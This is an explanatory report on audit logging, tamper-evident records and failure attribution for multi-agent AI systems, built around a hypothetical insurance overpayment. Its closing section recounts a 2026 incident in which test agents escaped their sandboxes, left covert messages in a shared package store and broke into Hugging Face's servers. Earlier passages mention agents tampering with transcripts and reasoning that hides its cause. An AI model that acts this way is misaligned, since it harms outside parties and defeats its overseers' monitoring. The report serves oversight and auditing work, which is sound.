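Removing the duplicates is difficult because a status update has no identifier or sequence number of its own. T1 correctly enters "working" twice, at 14:02:07 and 14:03:05, so a program that discarded every repeated state would delete the record of the task resuming after the approval. The insurer's own agents can put an event number in the update's open metadata field, which lets the replay program skip any number it has already applied. With a supplier's agent, it is safer to keep every delivery and mark suspected duplicates than to delete them.

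When an agent repeats an action, each attempt should have its own entry, linked to the instruction it was carrying out. For example, if the agent retries a payment because the reply to the first attempt was lost, and so pays the claimant twice, the record needs two payment events.

### Replaying is not re-running

Replay reads recorded results and never calls the model. When the program reaches event 3, it reads 4,200 from the list and continues. Re-running sends the same invoice to the model again, which may well return 420. Model output is usually partly random, and the supplier may have replaced the model since May. For an agent with tools, the databases it searches will have changed too. A correct reading in November doesn't show that the reading in May was correct, or that the May record is false.

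Re-running can still show whether an error recurs. If a developer sends the invoice to the same model version a hundred times and gets 4,200 thirty times, the misreading is a recurring fault. The developer has to disconnect the payment tool first, because an agent that repeats the whole task may pay the claimant again.

### What each entry should hold

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable design called the Action Audit Trail. It records tool calls with their parameters, the model's decisions, the request that triggered them, the reasoning and the time. Shared code wraps each function and writes an entry before and after it runs, and another if it fails, so developers don't have to add logging to every tool by hand. The first entry is particularly useful for payments. If the payments agent crashes halfway through a transfer, the insurer can see an entry with no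 matching result and know that it must ask the bank what happened.

Yu's sample code, which is only an illustration, falls short of the design. The entry written before an action has the function's name but not its parameters, and the entry for an error leaves the session identifier and the time at default values. Anyone who copied it would have the weakest entries for the actions that went wrong. For the claim, a fuller set of contents would be:

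| Content | In the claims case | What a reader could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The document reader's instructions and the scanned invoice | Whether the model received a legible invoice |
| Tool arguments | The claimant's account number and 4,200 euros | What the claims agent asked the payments agent to do |
| Result | The bank's confirmation and reference number | Whether the money left the account |
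| Model version | The exact version and settings, not just a product name | Whether a later test used the same model |
| Approval | The handler, the text on her screen, and what she approved | Whether the approval covered this payment |

The approval needs the most detail because Agent2Agent supplies so little of it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, notes that the specification deliberately doesn't define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how someone revokes it. Unless the insurer's entry includes these details, an auditor can't tell whether the handler's click at 14:03 allowed one payment or every payment the agent made that afternoon.

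### Full text or a reference

An entry can contain the full text of a prompt or only a reference to its location. Full text stays readable if the original disappears, and investigators can search it. But storing it also copies the claimant's bank details and the handler's questions into every entry whose prompt included them, where anyone with access to the event list can read them. Removing them later is awkward because nobody is supposed to change the list.

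References keep the list short and let the insurer protect sensitive text separately. But they are reliable only if what they point to stays available and unchanged. Agent2Agent lets an agent return a file as a web address, and one example in the specification includes an access token in the address. Such a link may stop working within days. Worse, somebody may replace the invoice with a corrected copy at the same address, and the record will then point to a document that the model never received.

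For the claim, it seems best to put the short facts that decide the case, such as the amount, the account and the words on the approval screen, in the entry itself. The invoice and the conversation can go in a separate store under the insurer's control, with a reference and a cryptographic hash for each in the entry. A hash is a short value computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash will no longer match the one in the entry.

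### Recorded reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and Yu wants the record to include it as evidence of why an agent acted. The reasoning is worth keeping, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the entry because it is more text from the same model and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. In experiments, models have changed their answers because of a hint in the prompt and then written reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, which is even less direct evidence of what the model computed.

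The document reader might have written that it took 4,200 from the line marked "total", when the real cause of the error could be a speck on the scan that hid a decimal point. A developer can test whether the speck was the cause by running the reader several times on the original scan and several times on a cleaned copy. If the wrong amount disappears when the speck is removed, that is better evidence than anything the model wrote about its reading.

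### Keeping only a sample

When several services sample their records, it matters whether they choose the same tasks. Suppose the claims agent, the document reader and the payments agent each keep 10% of tasks, and each chooses at random without regard to the others. A claim's record is whole only if all three happen to keep it:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

The insurer therefore has complete records of 0.1% of tasks, or about ten out of 10,000 claims. It has fragments of about 2,700 others, since the probability that at least one service keeps its part is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%. Many searches will therefore find something, such as the record of a payment without the record of its approval, and the reader may not realise that sampling removed the rest.

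If the services share one decision about whether to keep each task, 10% of tasks have a complete record. The insurer then has about 1,000 complete records in the same amount of storage. The service that starts the work can make the decision and pass it along with the trace identifier, or every service can apply the same calculation to the identifier and keep the task if the result falls in the lowest tenth. Either method fails if the handler's approval starts a new trace, as can happen after a pause. The two halves of the claim then get separate decisions, and only 1% of claims have a complete record. Basing the calculation on the claim number instead of the trace identifier avoids this.

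Even a shared sampling decision discards the records of nine claims in ten, and claim 7731 would probably be among them. Some companies wait until a task ends and keep the records of every failed task, which is a sensible way to find crashes. That wouldn't have saved this record, because T1 ended as "completed" and no program reported an error. The insurer can reasonably sample timings and other debugging detail, but it should keep every event that approves a payment, makes one or supplies the amount.

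## Protecting the record and checking that it is complete

The insurer controls the database that holds the entry for the handler's approval. In a dispute with her, it might prefer that the entry not mention the wrong amount on her screen. Anyone who relies on the entry needs to know that nobody has changed it since 12 May. They also need to know whether the software recorded everything it should have, which is much harder to check.

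### Hash chains

The hashes that reveal a changed invoice can also protect the list of entries itself. The usual choice for audit trails is SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes whatever the length of the input. In a hash chain, the program computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new entry together. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, a design for controlling what agents may do, uses essentially this formula:

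$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $\parallel$ means joining the two, and $H$ is the hash function. For the first entry, the program uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash.

Suppose someone changes the second of the three entries below to say that the handler did open the invoice. An auditor then recomputes every hash from the current entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

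| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document reader returns 4,200 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Handler approves 4,200 EUR, invoice not opened | 52fa | e37d |
| 3 | Payments agent transfers 4,200 EUR | a8d0 | 1f66 |

Nobody changed the third entry, but its hash does not match either, because it depends on the second hash. The first mismatch is at entry 2, so the auditor knows to look there.

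In *Agent Flight Recorder*'s hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the one before it, so the last entry is unprotected until another follows. When the researchers edited a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, the chain alone revealed every edit except the one to the final entry. A chain also gives little protection against someone who controls the whole database and can recalculate the hashes. The auditor therefore needs at least one hash stored where the insurer can't change it.

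### Merkle trees

To check an entry in a chain, an auditor needs all the entries between it and a hash they trust. The claimant's lawyer should not read those other entries. A Merkle tree lets someone check one entry without reading the others. The program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains.

The previous section listed eight events for the claim, of which the handler's approval was number 5. This is what the insurer would have to supply to prove that event 5 belongs to the log:

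```
root                           verifier already has this
|-- hash of 1 to 4             supplied
`-- hash of 5 to 8
    |-- hash of 5 and 6
    |   |-- hash of 5          verifier computes from the entry
    |   `-- hash of 6          supplied
    `-- hash of 7 and 8        supplied
```

The verifier hashes the approval, combines it with the three supplied hashes in order, and checks that the result equals the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of $n$ entries needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries, which agrees with the formula. The same kind of tree can prove that an old version of a log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one.

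The insurer could therefore give a court the approval and its proof without revealing the handler's question about gradual damage. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts the content of each entry with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys for just those three.

### Signatures and outside time stamps

All this depends on the verifier having the original root. The insurer can sign the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the insurer signed it. But the insurer could use the same key to sign the root of a rewritten log.

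An outside time stamp makes later changes to the record detectable. The insurer sends the root, which reveals nothing about the claim, to a time-stamping company that signs, dates and returns it. If somebody rewrites the May entries in November, the new root won't match the one stamped in May. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes such a stamp as evidence that a record existed no later than a certain time and has not changed since. The stamp doesn't show that the record was true when the software wrote it.

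*Agent Flight Recorder* compares several places to store a root, and considers a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten enough for an internal audit. Parties who have agreed in advance whom to trust can use a time-stamping company or a public append-only log. A public blockchain suits parties with no such agreement. The researchers estimated that storing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary Ethereum network, compared with $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain itself.

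For the insurer, a time-stamping company is probably enough. Racioppi recommends the "qualified" time stamps that EU law presumes to be sound. How often the insurer gets a stamp matters more than who provides it, because entries written since the last stamp have no outside protection. With a daily stamp, the handler's approval would be unprotected until that night.

### Integrity and completeness

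Hash chains, signatures and time stamps protect the integrity of a record, which means that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them. They do not show whether the record is complete, that is, whether the software recorded everything it should have. If the software never writes an entry for a payment, the chain links the entry before the payment directly to the one after it. All the hashes still match, the signature is valid and the time stamp is correct.

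Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better cryptography can't close this gap. Zhao starts from what an auditor needs to check a claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each one, and a rule for judging the claim. For example, the insurer might claim that a person approved every agent payment above 1,000 euros in May, under version 12 of its rules. The auditor can find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

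Suppose the agents' log shows two such payments, both with approvals. Those may have been the only two, or an agent may have made a third, unapproved payment that the software didn't log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third payment, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers the same entries in either case.

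One payment on the bank's statement is enough to contradict the claim that every payment was approved, if a complete list of approvals has no entry for it. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any unapproved payment.

The proofs assume that the independent record is accurate and outside the operator's control, and that the operator's own log may omit actions but contains no invented ones. Real records will often not meet these assumptions, but the main conclusion barely depends on them, because it follows whenever two different histories can produce the same log.

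An outside record can also reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a signed and chained log shows three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The insurer can avoid this last ambiguity by giving its payments agent a bank login that no person uses.

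### The 28 false records

To support the argument, Zhao cites an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They took aider, a coding agent, and added a hash chain to the record its own software keeps. They then made the software write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the AI model. In the other 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that all the tests had passed.

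The hash chain flagged none of the 28 falsifications. It could not have, because the software computed the hashes from the false entries. The researchers also kept a ledger, outside the agent's software, of what passed between the software and the model. Comparing the ledger with the record exposed all 28, because omitted items appeared only in the ledger and invented items only in the record.

This was an easy test for the ledger because the researchers knew what they were looking for. In a harder test, they used a model from another company and fixed the comparison rules before any records existed. The rules caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and an insurance claim that lasts months could produce more confusing records.

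Deliberate falsification does occur, and Brömme cites investigators who found that agents in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face had tried to tamper with transcripts. But Dai and colleagues found large gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked at least one call, and 37 of 412 calls were missing.

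Careful readers can miss a gap because an incomplete record can still look orderly. The best AI reader identified 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. Human readers, judged by majority verdict, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

### Logging outside the agent's software

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The insurer would therefore have to add a second record itself.

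Tool calls can be logged in a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. In Racioppi's design, the tools accept connections only from the proxy, so an agent can't reach them any other way. This is a good reason to expect a complete log, but so far there is only a plan for measuring its completeness.

A record kept by a separate program can still depend on what the agents report. In Zhang's system, a separate program records agents' actions, but the agents carry out the actions and report the results. The program checks the format of a report, but not whether it is true. The system also has no defence against someone with full administrative control of the machine.

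An outside log also records only the actions that pass through the routes it monitors. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) first considered monitoring the command shell, the text interface through which agents run programs, but this would have missed actions taken with the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files. The study therefore added each agent's own event stream, so part of its record again depends on the agent's software.

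Dai and colleagues' ledger records both the model traffic and the programs and files on the machine. If the insurer's own staff run such a ledger, an outsider has to trust them not to rewrite it. Checking the model traffic against the AI provider's copy can help. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. For two other agents, which received their replies as a continuous stream, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

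A ledger of model traffic would also hold a second copy of the handler's question about gradual damage. Zhao recommends limiting a second record to the fields needed to decide the claim. For payments, these might be the amount, account, time and reference number.

### Receipts from the service that receives the call

The company that receives an agent's request can also act as the witness. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol, Sello, in which the receiving service signs a receipt for each call. In the claims case, the bank would sign a receipt for the transfer, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and post it to a public append-only log. Neither the agent nor the company running it has the bank's signing key, so neither can forge the receipt.

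The receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, not their text. The insurer would have to keep its own copy of the payment instruction and show that the hashes match.

If an agent acts without calling an outside service, there is no receipt. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. The public log might return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and all ten would pass every check. Above all, services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. For payments, the insurer can get much of the benefit from ordinary bank statements.

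The measured delays are short compared with a model call, which usually takes seconds. The figures come from different machines and workloads, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the delays.

| System | Measured cost | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | About 0.05 ms and 512 bytes per event | Actions that never reach the recorder |
| Zhang | 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action | False reports from agents, and administrators who rewrite the log |
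| Dai and colleagues | About 0.5 to 1.2 ms per model call, and storage of 1.08 to 2.78 times the original record | An operator who controls the ledger, where no provider copy exists |
| Racioppi | None yet | Evidence that the proxy's log is complete in practice |
| Figuera | 0.45 ms to create a receipt, 0.28 ms to check it, 467 bytes each | Actions without a call, collusion, missing search results, adoption |

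### A test of coverage

Auditors have long tested whether a company's books are complete by taking events from an independent source and looking for each one in the books. The insurer can test its record of its agents' payments the same way.

1. Define the events, for example all payments made through the payments agent's bank login in May.
2. Get the full list from the bank, not from any of the insurer's agents.
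3. Draw 100 payments at random before anyone looks at the agents' record.
4. Search the record for each payment by the bank's reference number, and check the amount and account.
5. Count a payment as missing if there is no entry for it, and find out why.
6. Draw entries from the record and look for them on the bank's statement, to catch payments that never happened.

Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage (whether an action appears in the record) from fidelity (whether its entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened). The insurer should score them separately, because a payment whose entry omits the approver counts as found in step 4, but the entry may be useless to someone who wants to know who authorised the payment.

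Suppose the auditor finds all 100. If the record contained a share $p$ of all the payments, the probability of that result would be $p^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

$$p^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.97$$

If all 100 sampled payments are in the record, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it contains at least about 97% of all payments. If one of the 100 is missing, that minimum falls to about 95%. To raise it to 99% at the same confidence, the auditor would have to sample 299 payments and find every one.

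If the agents made 10,000 payments in May, even a perfect score on the sample is compatible with almost 300 missing entries, which may include the largest payments. Since the bank's list is electronic, a program could compare all 10,000, and the insurer should do that where it can. Sampling makes more sense when someone has to request each outside record separately, for instance from repair firms that received emails from an agent.

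The test works only for events that leave a trace elsewhere. The bank has a record of the transfer but not of the handler's approval. If the claims agent's own software records the approval, the insurer has no second source for it. Zhao proposes that a separate authorisation server record who approved the action and exactly what they approved. The insurer could then pick payments from the bank's statement and look for each approval on that server.

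### When every list has gaps

Sometimes no outside list is complete. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) adapts a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the agents' log contains 900 actions and a gateway's log contains 800, with 720 in both. The agents' log then contains 90% of the actions in the gateway's log. If it also contains 90% of the actions missing from the gateway's log, the true total is 900 divided by 0.9, or 1,000. The two logs together contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are in neither.

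Theodoro tested a version of this on a working system by repeatedly stopping and restarting the programs that forward log data. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. He excluded another 23 runs because of problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to just under 90%.

The method depends on the logs losing different actions. In these runs, both activity logs lost records during the same outages, and the interval estimated from those two alone contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The good results required a third source, a record of what the agents had changed by the end. In simulations, Theodoro raised the rate of loss by a fifth for actions that this third source didn't capture. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly wider, so an auditor would have had no warning that it was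 unreliable.

Numbering is simpler where a single program handles every action. If the payments agent numbers its instructions and the record goes from 41 to 43, 42 is missing. But a payment that bypasses the agent never gets a number, so the insurer would need the bank's statement to find it. When 5% of actions took another route in Theodoro's simulations, the estimated ranges based on numbering almost never contained the true total.

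## Finding the step that caused a failure

Even a complete record of claim 7731 does not mark which step was the mistake. All nine steps ran without an error message, and the task ended as "completed". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional programs, which raise an error at the point of failure. An agent can fail without raising one, and an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

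### Debugging the claim

The developer first gathers the trace by querying the claim number, which returns the nine entries, and then adds what those entries refer to: the scanned invoice, the document reader's instructions and the model version. The developer also checks for orphan steps at this stage, because if an entry is missing, the step after it can look like the source of the failure.

Next, the developer looks for the first wrong state by comparing states with a known fact, in this case the 420 euros on the invoice. The state history has eight events. After event 4 the proposed amount is 4,200, which is wrong. After event 2 there is no amount yet, so nothing is wrong. After event 3 the amount is 4,200, so the state first went wrong at event 3. Halving the list in this way took three comparisons, and would take about eight for a run of 167 steps. The method assumes that a wrong state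 stays wrong. If an agent corrects one mistake and then makes another, the developer has to read the events in order.

Every later event also contains the wrong amount, so the developer has to separate the first error from its consequences. The developer can do this by checking whether each step's output was right for its input. The payments agent was instructed to pay 4,200 euros and did so, which makes the transfer a consequence. The document reader made an error when it returned 4,200 for an invoice of 420, provided the invoice reached it intact. If the claims agent had shrunk the scan until the decimal point disappeared, the first error would be one step earlier.

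The handler's approval is harder to classify. She received a wrong figure, but also a link to the invoice with the right one. If the insurer's rules required her to open the invoice, her approval was a second error. If they didn't, she simply followed the on-screen instructions.

The developer then re-runs the task from just before the misreading, with one thing changed. The re-run uses recorded outputs for the earlier steps, keeps the payment tool disconnected, and runs only the scan reader live. If the developer suspects that a speck on the scan caused the misreading, they change only the scan. If they also changed the model, they couldn't tell which change had produced a correct result.

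One correct result is weak evidence that a repair worked. If the reader misreads the original scan 30% of the time, it has a 70% chance of reading it correctly with no repair. By the same arithmetic as in the coverage test, the developer needs nine correct readings in a row before the probability of getting them without a working repair falls below 5%. For a fault that appears in only 3% of runs, the developer needs 99 correct runs in a row.

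Finally, the developer confirms the repair by running the whole task and checking the amount it would have paid. A similar replay study in *VERSE* (2026) repeats a coding agent's recorded actions up to a chosen point, lets the agent continue until it stops, and grades the resulting code with the task's own tests. The insurer has no such tests, so it must assemble invoices with known amounts. These should include invoices that the old reader got right, because a program that removes specks may also remove decimal points.

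The fix can be made at a different step from the one that went wrong. Showing the invoice beside the amount on the approval screen would give handlers a chance to catch misreadings, whatever their cause.

### Which step counts as the cause

Researchers call this problem failure attribution: naming the agent, and the step, whose error decided the outcome. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed:

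$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with a correct action at step $t$, and $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success. For the claim, the formula selects the document reader's misreading. Someone still has to decide what counts as an error. Sending the invoice to a different reader would also have prevented the overpayment, but sending it to the usual one was not a mistake.

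*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is meant to catch errors and misses one, the paper attributes the failure to the missed check. If the handler's job was to compare the amount with the invoice, the claim could still have been corrected until she approved it, so her approval is the decisive step. Both definitions are reasonable, but here they select different steps, the program's and the handler's. The difference matters less to a developer than it may seem, since both steps may need repair, and who should answer for the loss is a separate question.

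### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, released in 2025, was the first benchmark for automated failure attribution. It contains 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 126 are short logs from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, and 58 are long logs from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under one coordinating agent. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 9.6 model calls in the short logs and 28.8 in the long ones. Experts labelled each log with the agent responsible for the failure and the earliest step whose error led to it.

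The benchmark introduced three ways of asking a model to find the step that caused a failure. Zhu and colleagues ran all three with GPT-4o, without telling it the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | What the model does | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs | Input per long log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | Reads everything and names a step | 11.9% | 2.9% | 17,000 tokens |
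| Step by step | Reads on until it judges a step to be mistaken | 14.0% | 7.5% | 80,000 tokens |
| Halving | Chooses the half with the mistake, then repeats | 15.6% | 6.3% | 35,000 tokens |
| Random choice | | 15.1% | 4.6% | none |

GPT-4o was hardly better than chance. Giving it the correct answer raised the best result to 20.1% on short logs and made no real difference on long ones. Halving the log works much better for the developer of the claims system, probably because the developer can check each state against a known amount, while the model can only pick the half that looks worse.

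Models name the right agent far more often than the right step. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o named the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases on Who&When. Naming the agent is easier because a log has only a few agents, and a model can name the right one while pointing to the wrong step.

### Fuller traces

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues found that the missing input made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the 184 cases. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems, and recorded each step's complete input, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

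They then removed parts of the same traces to measure what each part contributed. When GPT-4o investigated with the full trace, it identified the responsible agent with 66% accuracy and the step with 30%. With only the outputs, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. Most of the loss in step accuracy came from removing the inputs. In the claims case, the missing input would be the scan that the reader received.

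Chen and colleagues also tried an automated version of the re-run. The software proposed up to three suspect steps, changed the input to each, and checked whether the next three steps improved. Step accuracy rose only to 33%. The test did not attempt a full repair because, in their experience, many failures come from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step may not make the task succeed.

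All these figures come from runs in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer, or whether the code had passed its tests. Without that information, step accuracy on full traces was 26%. An insurer that hasn't yet noticed an overpayment lacks this kind of information too.

### Newer models and trained tools

Models newer than GPT-4o do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent commercial models on part of Who&When. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short logs, at 52%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long logs, at 39%. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long logs. The long-log percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so one log changes a score by almost four points and the ranking of the models means little. None of the studies in this section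 tested the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in autumn 2026.

Other researchers train small models to find the step. StepFinder converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses a small neural network to score how suspicious the step is, given the other steps. It also slightly favours early steps. It found the labelled step in 30% of short logs and 23% of long ones. On short logs it took 0.6 seconds per log, compared with 2.9 seconds for the fastest GPT-4o method, but on long logs the difference was small. Zhu and colleagues present this as an advantage over large language models. That was true of GPT-4o, but the newer models' figures don't support it.

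*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) scores steps using a graph of steps and agents, so a step's score also depends on what its agent did elsewhere in the run. The model identified the correct agent in 81% of cases and the correct step in 63% on TracerTraj, a collection it had also been trained on. On Who&When, without further training, those figures fell to 46% and 20%. The model was more useful as an aid to another model, since adding its scores to the prompt nearly doubled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step accuracy.

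| Source | Investigator | Failed runs | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, outputs only | TraceElephant | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, full traces | TraceElephant | 66% | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Who&When, short | 65% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Who&When, long | 79% | 39% |
| Zhu and colleagues | StepFinder | Who&When, short | not given | 30% |
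| Zhu and colleagues | StepFinder | Who&When, long | not given | 23% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ASCon | TracerTraj | 81% | 63% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ASCon | Who&When, all | 46% | 20% |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Who&When, all | 59% | 22% |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's scores | Who&When, all | 67% | 43% |

### Errors that researchers insert

Labelling real failures by hand is slow, so the larger collections create failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the original benchmark, has 12,326 failed runs. Each repeats the start of a successful run exactly, then continues after an inserted error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the collection, *Who&When Pro* keeps only the errors that turn success into failure, so the cause is known. *AgenTracer*, the source of TracerTraj, also uses inserted errors.

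The labels are sound, but inserting an error can have side effects that reveal its location. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro. The agent had recorded its reasoning at each step, but the steps after an inserted error had none. A rule that picked the last step with reasoning, without reading its content, found the error in 310 of the 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which read the runs, found it in 59%.

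Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but they had learned to find where the text stopped rather than the error. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while general models without this training lost at most 9.

In another collection, Xu and Gao compared inserted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A simple classifier that saw only one turn at a time located 66% of the inserted errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The two groups also contained different kinds of task, which may account for part of the gap. Still, an insurer choosing a commercial tool should ask for its accuracy on natural failures, since the error in claim 7731 was a natural one.

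### Why attribution stays hard

Several errors may cause a failure together. The insurer lost money because the reader misread the invoice and the approval step let the wrong figure through, and correcting either error would have prevented the loss. The formula above has more trouble when correcting one error isn't enough. Suppose the claims agent had also picked up the wrong account number. If only the amount or only the account number were corrected, the task would still fail, so no step would qualify as decisive.

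Many failures have no decisive step even without such complications. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked after every step of 596 failed runs of simulated airline and retail tasks whether the agent could still reach the goal. The goal became unreachable in only 66 runs. In the other 530, the agent could still have reached it right up to the end. Choosing one step in such a run as the cause of failure therefore depends on a convention for assigning blame.

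Experts also disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. All three agreed on only 16% of the marked steps, and 56% were marked by only one expert. The experts often had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Chen and colleagues' three annotators agreed more, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they had to choose one step under a shared rule, which removes many ways to disagree.

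Benchmarks with a single correct answer make models look worse than they are, according to In and colleagues. They recommend asking models from several companies and ranking the steps by how many answers include them. In their tests, combinations of models matched the experts' rankings better than any single model did. This is a good way to list steps that may have caused the failure, but it doesn't show that any of them did, because the experts read the logs and did not re-run the tasks.

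The relevant step is hard to find in a long log. Among the 270 failed runs in *Fine-MFA* (2026), those by agents that operate a computer through its screen had a median of 167 steps. In more than half of the 270 runs, explaining the failure required images, as it does in the claims case. Errors near the start are especially easy to miss. For Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues report a step accuracy of 8% when the error was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third, where the signs of failure are closer to their cause.

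### What to leave to people

Software can gather the trace, find where 4,200 first appears, suggest which steps may be at fault and run the tests with the payment tool disconnected. The insurer shouldn't let it decide the cause and change the agents by itself. Even in the best results, software names the wrong step in about half of short logs and six in ten long ones, so automatic repairs would often alter a step that was working.

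A list of suspect steps is safer than a single answer, as long as the developer is free to look beyond it. The three steps StepFinder ranked as most suspicious included the labelled one in 60% of short logs but only 30% of long ones. Before relying on any such tool, the insurer should test it on its own past failures that developers have already re-run to confirm the cause.

A person should also decide whether the handler's approval was an error. That depends on what her job was, what the screen showed and how much time she had, much of which may not be in the trace. A developer can run the document reader a hundred times on the same scan, but can't repeat the handler's decision, because she now knows the invoice was for 420 euros. If a tool identifies her approval as the decisive step, that result is an untested guess, and the insurer should keep it out of her personnel file.

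## Reconstructing an incident: the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The water-damage claim involved three agents and nine steps, so one developer could read its record in an afternoon. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved about 700 agents. OpenAI was running them in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent works in its own sealed environment and tries to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. About 1,200 agents in the test found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and the attackers came from this group. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that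 its agents had been involved.

### Matching two companies' records

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The two companies had no task or trace identifiers in common, so they had to connect their records by other means. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the package store. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to a break-in. Hugging Face's investigation also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Two unrelated intruders might have found the same leaked credentials, but they were unlikely to have also used the same storage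 account.

OpenAI's records had contained signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store in the same way, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

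### The material

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises, mainly from a copy of the message board and a set of agent transcripts.

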